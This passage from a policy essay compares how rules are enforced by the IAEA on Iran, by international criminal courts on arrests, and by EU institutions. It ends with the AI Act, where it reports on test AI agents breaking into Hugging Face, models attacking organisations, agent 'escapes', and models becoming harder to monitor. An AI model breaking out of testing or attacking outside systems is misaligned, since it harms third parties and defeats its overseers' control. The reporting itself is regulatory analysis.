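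In practice, the dispute has left the sanctions without UN supervision. The Council's committee on Iran did not meet in the year after its revival because Russia and China blocked its work, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. They also kept the panel of experts from starting. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that the secretary-general proposed members but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. By 1 October, the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

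Snapback removed the veto only from the decision to restore sanctions. Russia and China could not block that decision, but they could still refuse to apply the sanctions, and they could stop the UN from investigating anyone else who refused.

### The referral of September 2026

A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were hit again. In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, but Iran did not. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to send the Council the report it had put off since June 2025. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

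The United States and the three European countries had proposed the resolution. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) argued on their joint behalf that the statute required the report and that the Board had already waited over a year to give Iran another chance. By ABP Live's count, the Board had deferred the report three times.

Iran argues that the attacks have changed its obligations. In a note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), its mission in Vienna says that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and complains that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has not condemned the strikes. Grossi replies that no state can suspend such obligations on its own. An American diplomat told the Council that IAEA inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, a worse war zone. Iran's argument is reasonable for wrecked buildings that may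 hold unexploded bombs. It is less convincing for undamaged sites, where Iran has also refused access, except at the Bushehr power station.

Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported that the IAEA's remote monitoring had found no attempt to repair the bombed plants, but the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Grossi suggested in a report of 13 November that the inspectors return gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At a Board meeting six days later, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that at the end of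 the month Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again ruled out inspections while Iran was under threat of attack and the agency refused to condemn the strikes. The Council has taken no new measures against Iran since the referral.

### What detection is worth when nobody acts

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| Step | Iraq, 1991–2003 | North Korea, from 1993 | Iran, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
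| Makes the rule | Security Council, in addition to the NPT | NPT and safeguards agreement, later the Council | NPT and safeguards agreement, and the Council |
| Detects a breach | UNSCOM and the IAEA, with American intelligence | IAEA, with American satellite images | IAEA |
| Declares it | IAEA Board and the Council | IAEA Board | IAEA Board |
| Decides the response | Council, then the United States and Britain on their own | Council, but only after the first nuclear test | Council through snapback; Israel and the United States on their own |
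| Carries it out | Customs services everywhere; American and British forces | Customs services, mainly China's | States that recognise the sanctions; Israeli and American forces |

After the failure in Iraq before 1991, the inspectors did their work reasonably well in all three cases. The outcomes differed because of what states did next.

In his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government thinking of breaking an arms treaty would worry less about being caught than about what would follow, and that democracies in particular might find reasons to do nothing. North Korea fits his argument well, since the IAEA caught it thirteen years before its first nuclear test. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, similarly called Iran's referral to the Security Council "an exercise in futility"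 because Russia and China would block any action there (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

Still, inspection achieved something in each case. The warning about North Korea led to an agreement that kept its plutonium plants shut for eight years, even though the Council had done almost nothing. Inspectors produce evidence that governments can use at home and with their allies. That evidence can also clear a state, as ElBaradei's findings on Iraq did. When the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, it gave Russia and China a reason to vote for sanctions that they might otherwise have dismissed as an American project.

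The deterrent effect is harder to judge, because nobody can count the governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it. Safeguards make it risky to take material from a declared plant, so a state that wants a weapon has to either build secret plants, which is slow and expensive, or expel the inspectors, which alerts everyone. This probably discourages countries with only a mild interest in a bomb. It did not stop North Korea, which was willing to be poor and isolated. Each time the penalty comes late or not at all, the risk looks smaller to the next government.

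Iklé's argument suggests that a credible threat of force would make up for a divided Council. Iraq in the early 1990s supports this, but the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 each drove the inspectors out. The attacks on Iran badly damaged its enrichment plants, but they also left the IAEA unable to account for uranium it had been measuring until June 2025. By late November 2026, the agency had not seen the material for 17 months. Iran now has another reason to keep inspectors away, since a government that expects more air strikes will not want to disclose where its uranium is.

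## International criminal courts and the arrest of suspects

International criminal courts act on individuals rather than states, as Hamilton recommended. They try people, including presidents and generals, for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. They have judges, prosecutors and a few prison cells but no police, so they depend on governments to arrest suspects.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has operated since 2002. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, has 125 members and covers crimes committed by their nationals or on their territory. When its judges issue a warrant, the court asks any state where the suspect may be to arrest the suspect. Under *Rome Statute Art. 89*, members "shall" comply, and *Rome Statute Art. 59* requires them to take immediate steps to make the arrest. A national judge then checks that the warrant applies to this person and that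 the police followed proper process and respected the suspect's rights. The judge may not consider whether the ICC was right to issue the warrant.

If a member refuses to arrest a suspect, the ICC's judges can declare it in breach and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where the members meet, or to the UN Security Council if the Council started the case. The Statute gives the Assembly no penalties to impose.

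### How the Yugoslavia tribunal got its suspects

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), an earlier court, had the same weakness and largely overcame it. The Security Council set it up in May 1993, during the war in Bosnia. Every UN member was required to cooperate with it, but the governments and armies sheltering the suspects did not. According to the ICTY's own history, it had so many fugitives and so few prisoners in its early years that much of its work was at risk. It issued its first indictment in November 1994, against a prison camp commander, Dragan Nikolić, who stayed free until 2000.

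About 60,000 NATO-led troops entered Bosnia under the peace agreement of late 1995. They were allowed to detain indicted people they came across, but their commanders did not search for suspects because they feared casualties and renewed fighting. This changed in 1997. The tribunal's prosecutor, Louise Arbour, had begun to keep some indictments secret so that suspects would not hide, and a new British government was more willing to take risks. On 10 July, British special forces arrested one man in the town of Prijedor and killed another, who had shot at them. The fighting that commanders had feared did not break out, and NATO-led troops detained more than two dozen suspects over the following years. In October 1997, ten Bosnian Croats gave themselves up after the United States put pressure on Croatia.

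Foreign troops could not make arrests inside Serbia or Croatia, so Western governments made their support conditional on cooperation with the tribunal. The tribunal had indicted Slobodan Milošević in 1999, while he was president of Yugoslavia, and he lost power in October 2000. The US Congress made aid to the new government depend on cooperation with the tribunal by 31 March 2001, and Serbian police moved to arrest him that weekend. Serbia's prime minister, Zoran Đinđić, sent him to The Hague on 28 June, a day before a donors' conference that pledged about $1.3 billion. In 2003 a member of a special police unit that had mutinied over such arrests shot and killed Đinđić.

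The European Union (EU) had more to offer than aid. In March 2005 it postponed membership talks with Croatia because a general, Ante Gotovina, was still at large. The talks opened that October, once the prosecutor had reported that Croatia was cooperating fully, and Spanish police caught Gotovina in Tenerife in December. Serbia took much longer to give up Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, and his army commander, Ratko Mladić:

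- **July 1995:** The tribunal indicts both men. Mladić later lives in Serbia under army protection for several years.
- **May 2006:** The EU breaks off talks with Serbia on an association agreement, a step towards membership, because Serbia has not handed over Mladić.
- **June 2007:** The talks resume after the arrest of one of Mladić's deputies.
- **April 2008:** The EU signs the agreement, but the Netherlands and Belgium stop it from taking effect.
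- **July 2008:** A government that favours EU membership takes office in Belgrade. Two weeks later Serbian agents arrest Karadžić, who has been working there as an alternative healer under a false name.
- **May 2011:** Serbian police arrest Mladić at a relative's house in a village.
- **March 2012:** Serbia becomes a candidate for EU membership.

The last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, was in custody by 20 July 2011. All 161 people the tribunal had indicted were then accounted for, but it did not try them all. Northeastern University School of Law counts 89 convictions, 18 acquittals, and 37 cases that ended because the suspect died or the prosecutor withdrew the indictment. The tribunal had planned to finish in 2010 but closed at the end of 2017, a delay Kosovo 2.0 attributes partly to late arrests and uncooperative states.

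Admission to the EU needs every member's consent, so the Dutch could hold out when other governments were ready to settle for Serbian promises, and for years they did. Their veto helped the tribunal, just as a veto helped enforcement in the snapback mechanism for Iran. But the arrest also depended on having someone in Belgrade who could act on this pressure. Karadžić had been in the city for years, and he was arrested within weeks of a change in the government and in the leadership of the security service.

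### Visits that did not end in arrest

The ICC has never been able to rely on an army stationed where its suspects are, or on a reward as large as EU membership to persuade governments to hand them over. Several member states have let people wanted by the court visit and leave without arresting them.

Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, flew to Johannesburg in June 2015 for an African Union summit. The International Criminal Court (ICC) had issued warrants against him in 2009 and 2010 over atrocities in Darfur. South Africa had put its duties to the ICC into national law in the *Implementation of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court Act, 2002*, so a local human rights group could go to court. A judge ordered the government to keep al-Bashir in the country while the court heard the case. The next day the court ordered his arrest, but by then his plane had left from a military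 air base. South African appeal judges and the ICC later found that the government had broken the law.

The ICC wants Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, for the deportation of Ukrainian children. He visited Mongolia, a member of the court, in September 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Tajikistan* (2025) recounts that ICC judges found Mongolia in breach seven weeks later and referred it to the Assembly. The Assembly took note and made non-cooperation a standing item on its agenda. Putin went to Tajikistan, another member, in October 2025 and November 2026. On the day of the second visit, Tajikistan notified the UN that it was leaving the court.

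In November 2024, the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, over the war in Gaza. The next day, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, invited him to visit. When Netanyahu came in April 2025, Hungary did not arrest him, and it announced that day that it would withdraw from the court. It argued that the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, had never become part of Hungarian law. The ICC's judges rejected this argument that July and found that Hungary had breached its duty to arrest him.

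All these governments could cite a legal doubt, since international law normally protects sitting heads of state from arrest abroad. The Rome Statute removes that protection, but Sudan, Russia and Israel never joined it. The ICC's judges hold that no such immunity exists before an international court. Many lawyers disagree, and a government that wants to avoid making an arrest can use their argument whether or not it believes it.

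The more likely reason is that making an arrest would have worse consequences for a member than refusing. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and said it imported 95 percent of its oil products from its neighbours. The Kremlin has called an arrest of Putin a "declaration of war", according to The Asian Age's *Tajikistan Announces ICC Exit on Day of Putin’s Visit* (2026). By contrast, a member that refuses to make an arrest can expect an adverse ruling and some criticism from European governments.

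### Why the Philippines gave up Duterte

On paper, the Philippines had even less reason to obey the ICC, because it had left the court in 2019. Rodrigo Duterte, then president, withdrew the country after the ICC began to examine the killings in his "war on drugs". Withdrawal does not end the court's authority over crimes committed beforehand, so the investigation continued.

In 2022 Rodrigo Duterte's family helped Ferdinand Marcos Jr. win the Philippine presidency, and Duterte's daughter Sara became vice-president. Marcos said repeatedly that his government would not help the ICC. The alliance broke up. In November 2024 Sara Duterte said publicly that she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were killed, and in February 2025 the lower house of Congress impeached her. ICC judges issued a confidential warrant against her father on 7 March. Four days later Philippine officials arrested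 him and put him on a plane to the Netherlands, as Head Topics' *Rodrigo Duterte ICC trial opens in The Hague* recounts. His trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty.

It is hard to imagine Duterte's arrest happening while his family and the Marcos family were still allies. But saying that Marcos used the ICC to get rid of a rival would be too simple. The arrest angered Duterte's many supporters two months before an election, and a president who thought only of votes might have waited.

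Two Libyan cases make it fairly easy to separate a state's fear of the consequences of surrendering a suspect from its other motives. The ICC wanted Osama Elmasry Njeem and Khaled El Hishri for crimes at the same prison in Tripoli. Italian police arrested Njeem in January 2025, but two days later he was free and the government flew him home on a state aircraft. Ministers blamed errors in the paperwork and said he was dangerous. Critics pointed out that Italy relies on Libyan forces to hold back migrants. Germany, which had much less to fear from Tripoli, arrested El Hishri that July and, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, had surrendered him by 1 December.

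In nearly every successful case, the suspect had lost power or had never held much, and the government that made the arrest either wanted something in return or had little to lose. Legal duty also had some influence. Germany acted without reward, and South African judges enforced the Rome Statute against their own government. But legal duty alone has not yet led any member state to arrest another country's serving head of state.

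The International Criminal Court has issued a little over 60 arrest warrants (University of Minnesota, *International Criminal Court*). In the middle of 2026, 32 publicly known warrants were still outstanding (Akane 2026, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*). The true number is higher because other warrants, which the court's president, Tomoko Akane, has called "numerous", remain secret (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Rule of Law 'Routinely Challenged', Says ICC Head*).

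### What a warrant does without an arrest

Supporters of the court often reply that a warrant punishes a suspect even if nobody carries it out. The evidence on travel partly supports them. In 2023 Putin was due at a summit in Johannesburg, but he stayed away after a South African court reaffirmed the duty to arrest him. South Africa had failed to detain al-Bashir under the same law, but this time the ruling came before the planned visit. Human Rights Watch says member states have also moved meetings or asked a wanted leader's government to send someone else.

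It is unclear how much the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant constrains Putin. He has travelled less since he invaded Ukraine in 2022, but many Western governments would not have invited him even without the warrant. He can still visit China, India and the United States, which are not members of the court, and two members, Mongolia and Tajikistan, have hosted him without arresting him.

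There is less evidence that warrants remove leaders from office. The best example is Karadžić, who gave up his posts in July 1996, but he did so because the Bosnian peace agreement barred fugitives from the tribunal from holding office and American diplomats insisted that he step down. Milošević lost an election 16 months after his indictment, for mostly domestic reasons. Al-Bashir stayed in power for ten years after his first warrant, until protests and a coup removed him, and Sudan still did not hand him over. Uhuru Kenyatta won Kenya's presidency in 2013 while facing ICC charges, in a campaign that presented the court as foreign interference. Duterte was elected mayor of Davao in May 2025 while detained in The Hague. A warrant may even give leaders another reason to stay in power, since arrest becomes likely once they leave office.

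An arrest warrant does not expire. Even if one government shelters a suspect, a later one may hand them over, as happened with Slobodan Milošević and Rodrigo Duterte. So the ICC can sometimes wait until a government is willing to act. Waiting is suited to punishing past crimes, but it would be of little use against a danger that has to be stopped within days.

### Sanctions and withdrawals in 2026

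The court can wait for arrests only if it survives, and both the United States and Russia have put pressure on it. In February 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an order for sanctions on people involved in ICC investigations of Americans or of allies such as Israel. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned 13 of the court's judges, prosecutors and staff, including nine of its 18 judges. WTOP News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026) reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to between three and a half and 15 years in prison.

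On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. US licences allow most routine dealings with the court, such as salaries, rent and contributions from members, until 7 April 2027 (Libnanews, *CPI*, 2026). After that, a company that serves the court risks being penalised. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that banks outside the United States may also drop the court for fear of losing access to the American financial system. The court has begun moving some of its computers from Microsoft to open-source software.

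The US government wants the International Criminal Court to give up jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states. Members meeting in The Hague on 30 November were discussing who should lead talks with the Americans, but diplomats expected no agreement on reforms, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. Some thought the members could "clarify" whether the court may prosecute serving leaders of non-members. One idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to activate its blocking statute, a law meant to protect European firms from foreign sanctions. The EU had not done so by late November.

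Members have also started to leave. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) lists seven that decided to withdraw within a year: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan. American pressure explains only some of these decisions. The military rulers of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali called the court an instrument of "neocolonial repression" well before the United States began urging members to leave in July 2026. The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* reports that Chad said an American official had phoned on 23 July and asked it to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its exit four days later. Hungary, by contrast, cancelled its withdrawal after a change of government.

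Leaving the ICC takes a year, so all seven are still members and must still make arrests. If they all leave, 118 members will remain. The sanctions are probably the greater threat, because the court can hold trials without a few small members but not if it cannot pay its staff or use its software. It plans to open El Hishri's trial on 4 May 2027, about four weeks after the American licences run out.

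## The European Union

The European Union relies on its members' police and courts almost as heavily as the International Criminal Court does, yet governments obey it far more often. Its 27 member states let it make laws on trade, competition, farming, the environment and many other subjects. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected Parliament jointly pass most of these laws. The European Commission proposes the laws and pursues those who break them, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets them. The EU has no army and no police with their own power of arrest. Its border agency, Frontex, employs armed officers, but they take orders from the country they work in.

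### National judges

In 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos brought a chemical used in glue into the Netherlands from West Germany. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 percent. The company thought it owed 3 percent, because the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, forbade members to raise duties on trade with each other. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether a company could rely on the treaty. The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments argued that it could not, because only the Commission or another member state could complain about a breach.

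The Court ruled against them in 1963. It held that the treaty gave individuals rights as well as imposing duties on states, and that national courts had to protect those rights. Under this principle, which lawyers call direct effect, people can rely on a European rule in their own country's courts without a further national law.

A year later the Court heard a case over an unpaid electricity bill of about 1,900 lire, or three dollars. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, owned shares in a power company that Italy had nationalised, and he refused to pay the new state utility, ENEL. He claimed that the nationalisation law broke the treaty. The Italian government replied that an Italian judge had to apply the Italian law, which was newer than the treaty. In *Costa v ENEL*, the Court set out the doctrine of supremacy, under which European law takes precedence even over a later national statute,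 because otherwise any parliament could cancel its obligations by legislating again.

Together the two rulings allow someone who thinks a government has broken EU law to sue in an ordinary national court. The judge can pause the case and ask the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the EU rule means, and a court of last resort normally has to ask. The national judge then decides the case, and officials carry out the judgment like any other. A government that wants to keep breaking the rule can no longer quietly do nothing, because it has to defy its own judges. Hamilton had hoped for the same effect in the American union.

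The treaty mentioned neither doctrine, so the Court needed national judges to accept them, which took decades. Italy's constitutional court fully accepted them in 1984, and France's highest administrative court did so in 1989. In 1990 Britain's highest court suspended part of an Act of Parliament at the request of Spanish-owned fishing companies. Some constitutional courts still reserve the right to disagree. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court declared that the Court in Luxembourg had exceeded its powers in a ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, although the German central bank kept buying the bonds.

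The system also depends on national judges being independent. After 2015 a new Polish government took control of the country's constitutional court and set up a disciplinary chamber that could punish other judges, including for how they applied EU law. A court ruling against Poland was a weak remedy for this.

### Penalties deducted from EU payments

If a state ignores a judgment of the Court of Justice, the Commission can take the state back to the Court and ask for a fine. The Court can also attach a daily penalty to an urgent order while a case is still open. The best-known examples involve Poland and Hungary.

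| Dispute | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, logging in the Białowieża forest, 2017 | Threat of at least €100,000 a day | Poland stopped the logging and paid nothing |
| Poland, Turów coal mine, 2021–22 | €500,000 a day, about €68 million in all | Mining went on until Poland settled with the Czech Republic |
| Poland, disciplinary chamber, 2021–23 | €1 million a day, halved in April 2023; about €556 million in all | Poland replaced the chamber with a somewhat milder one |
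| Hungary, treatment of asylum seekers, from June 2024 | €200 million, plus €1 million a day | Hungary still had not complied a year later |

Poland refused to pay its penalties over the Turów mine and the disciplinary chamber, and Hungary refused to pay its €200 million fine. The Commission deducted the money from funds it owed them for roads, farms and other purposes, and in 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the deductions for Turów. The EU thus enforced the penalties itself. Here the states were waiting for money from the EU, whereas in the 1780s the American Congress was waiting for money from the states.

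The daily penalties have a mixed record. A penalty of €1 million a day comes to €365 million a year, while Poland was receiving more than €10 billion a year net from the EU budget. A government that cares enough about a policy can treat the penalty as a running cost, as Hungary did.

Much larger sums were at stake when the EU made its payments to members conditional. In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary because of corruption risks, under a regulation that lets a qualified majority of governments withhold money. Under an older procedure, a member that undermines the rule of law can lose its vote, but only if all the other members agree, and for years Poland and Hungary had protected each other. The Commission also withheld Poland's share of the pandemic recovery fund, pending reforms to its treatment of judges. In February 2024, two months after an opposition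 coalition took office in Warsaw and promised those reforms, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion.

Voters removed that Polish government, and the blocked money was only one issue in the campaign. The pressure probably helped by giving the government's opponents something concrete to offer, as EU membership talks helped the Yugoslavia tribunal. But governments can also bargain for the release of blocked money. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary the day before a summit at which Hungary had threatened to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had met the conditions on its courts. The European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission.

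### France and Germany in 2003

The members that share the euro promised to keep their yearly budget deficits below 3 percent of national income. A state that persistently ran larger deficits was to make a deposit worth up to half a percent of its national income, which could become a fine. Germany had insisted on these penalties in the 1990s, mainly with Italy in mind.

Germany and France both exceeded the limit in 2002 and were on course to do so again in the next two years. The Commission detected the breaches from published statistics, and the Council formally declared them. In November 2003 the Commission asked the Council to order specific cuts, the last step before penalties. Such an order required a qualified majority of the euro countries' finance ministers. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own, and the proposals failed. The ministers then agreed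 to suspend both procedures, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. Portugal had broken the limit a little earlier and had made painful cuts to get back under it.

The Commission sued the Council, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had not followed the treaty's procedure. But the Court held that nobody could force the ministers to vote for the next step. The member states loosened the rules in 2005.

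After the euro crisis, the EU tried to fix its voting rule for fines. Since 2011, a proposed fine on a euro member has taken effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it. WTO rulings also take effect unless members reject them. No member has been fined for an excessive deficit under this rule. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits, but it set their penalties at zero on the Commission's advice. When the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked that year why it kept giving France more time, he answered, "because it is France". The new rule made it harder for ministers to block a penalty, but it could not make the Commission willing to propose one against a large member.

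### Powers over companies

The EU treats companies, which have no vote in the Council, much more firmly than it treats member states. The Commission investigates cartels and abuses of market power itself, and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Its officials arrive unannounced, copy files and seal rooms overnight. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million solely for a seal broken in 2006. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

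The European Central Bank has comparable powers over banks. Since November 2014 it has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, just over a hundred groups that hold more than 80% of the area's banking assets. It can demand more capital, reject directors and withdraw a licence. National authorities supervise the smaller banks and supply many of the staff for the teams that examine the large ones.

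Even in the EU, a national authority often has to carry out the last step of enforcement. If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission needs local police, and in many countries a local judge has to approve the use of force. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and the measures are not excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The EU treaties make Commission fines directly enforceable, but the Commission must enforce them under the civil procedure rules of the country where the company has its assets. Once a national official confirms that the decision is genuine, the Commission can use that country's bailiffs. It rarely has to, because large companies pay or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal.

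These national steps can cause trouble when a host state's interests differ from the EU's. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, whose European headquarters were there. Ireland did not want the money, because low taxes had brought Apple and many other companies to the country. The Commission had to start proceedings against Ireland before the money went into a blocked account in 2018. In February 2018 the European Central Bank declared the Latvian bank ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary to be failing or likely to fail. A Luxembourg court applied national insolvency law to the subsidiary and declined to wind it up.

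### The AI Act since August 2026

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses both arrangements. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most other AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes this division, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

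The Commission can now evaluate a model, require its provider to hand over documents or reduce a risk, and restrict access to the model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any company with worldwide turnover above €500 million. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or from loss of control over the model.

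| Step | General-purpose models | Most other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the rule | Council and Parliament | Council and Parliament |
| Detects a breach | AI Office, largely from what providers report | National authority |
| Declares it | Commission | National authority |
| Decides the response | Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | National authority or court |
| Carries it out | The provider; national bailiffs if it will not pay | National authority |

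In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some questions concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training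 data.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026), and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

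By early December, four months after its powers began, the Commission had sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. That would be faster than competition cases, which routinely take years, but much slower than the incidents themselves, which took days.

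Detection looks like the weakest of the five steps. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026), but its staff is small for the task. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

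The AI Act may also not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute its reach. However, the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that stem from "development". Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the attacks as a failure of the companies' risk assessment. A court may have to settle the question, which matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

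### The missing national authorities

The duties that fall to national authorities have gone worse. Member states had to name their supervisors by August 2025. In November 2026, 16 of the 27 had still not finished: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named none, and ten others had made only provisional decisions, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), citing Politico. In June Austria had a help desk to advise on the law but no authority to enforce it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, country-by-country list). Italy completed its arrangements on 8 October. The Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity agency Italy put in charge can inspect companies without notice.

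Small administrations and slow parliaments account for some of the delay. When the Commission criticised Estonia for its delay, the country's minister for digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, blamed changes to the law itself and said that the EU should set up a central authority instead (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). Governments rarely ask Brussels to take over a power, and Pakosta's proposal suggests that some states regard this kind of supervision as a burden they would gladly give up.

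Some member states' delays in setting up national authorities have already helped change the law for all of them. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk AI, which cover areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending regulation itself gives these delays as one reason, along with late technical standards.

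The Commission can take a state to court for not naming an authority, and a German member of the European Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, has asked it to do so. The procedure starts with a letter that gives the government two months to answer. Governments often miss deadlines for adopting EU rules. In September 2026 the Commission wrote to all 27 members because none had fully adopted new rules on industrial pollution, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* reported. Most of these cases end without a penalty, and on one day in November the Commission closed 55 that governments had resolved. But the Commission can be very slow to open a case. On the same day, it wrote to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name authorities under a law on deforestation, almost three years after the deadline of 30 December 2023 (EUbusiness'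 *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026)). At that pace, the first letters about AI authorities would go out in the summer of 2028.

Direct effect reduces EU law's dependence on national regulators. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone affected can enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so a victim in Austria does not have to wait for an Austrian regulator. Such lawsuits suit cases where an identifiable person has been harmed, but they are little help against a risk that nobody outside the AI company can see.

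Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* for taking enforcement away from both national authorities and the Commission. They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them very unevenly. In 2024 the German data protection authorities issued 416 fines, while those in a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. They also describe the Commission as having conflicting aims, because it enforces rules against foreign companies while seeking good relations with those companies' governments. A separate agency would reduce that conflict, though member states would still appoint its leaders and pay for it.

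### Why American companies listen

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where the Commission cannot send inspectors backed by police, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce an EU fine. The EU's leverage over them comes from its market of some 450 million consumers and the businesses that serve them. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it developed the model.

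Suppose a provider has worldwide sales of €40 billion, makes a fifth of them in the EU, and keeps a quarter of those EU sales as profit, or €2 billion a year. The largest possible fine is €1.2 billion, so a provider that expected one such fine would pay it and stay. A ban would cost it €2 billion every year. Losing access to the market is therefore a stronger threat than the fine. The threat stops working if obeying the rules would cost the provider more than €2 billion a year, for instance by delaying its releases worldwide, because leaving would then be cheaper.

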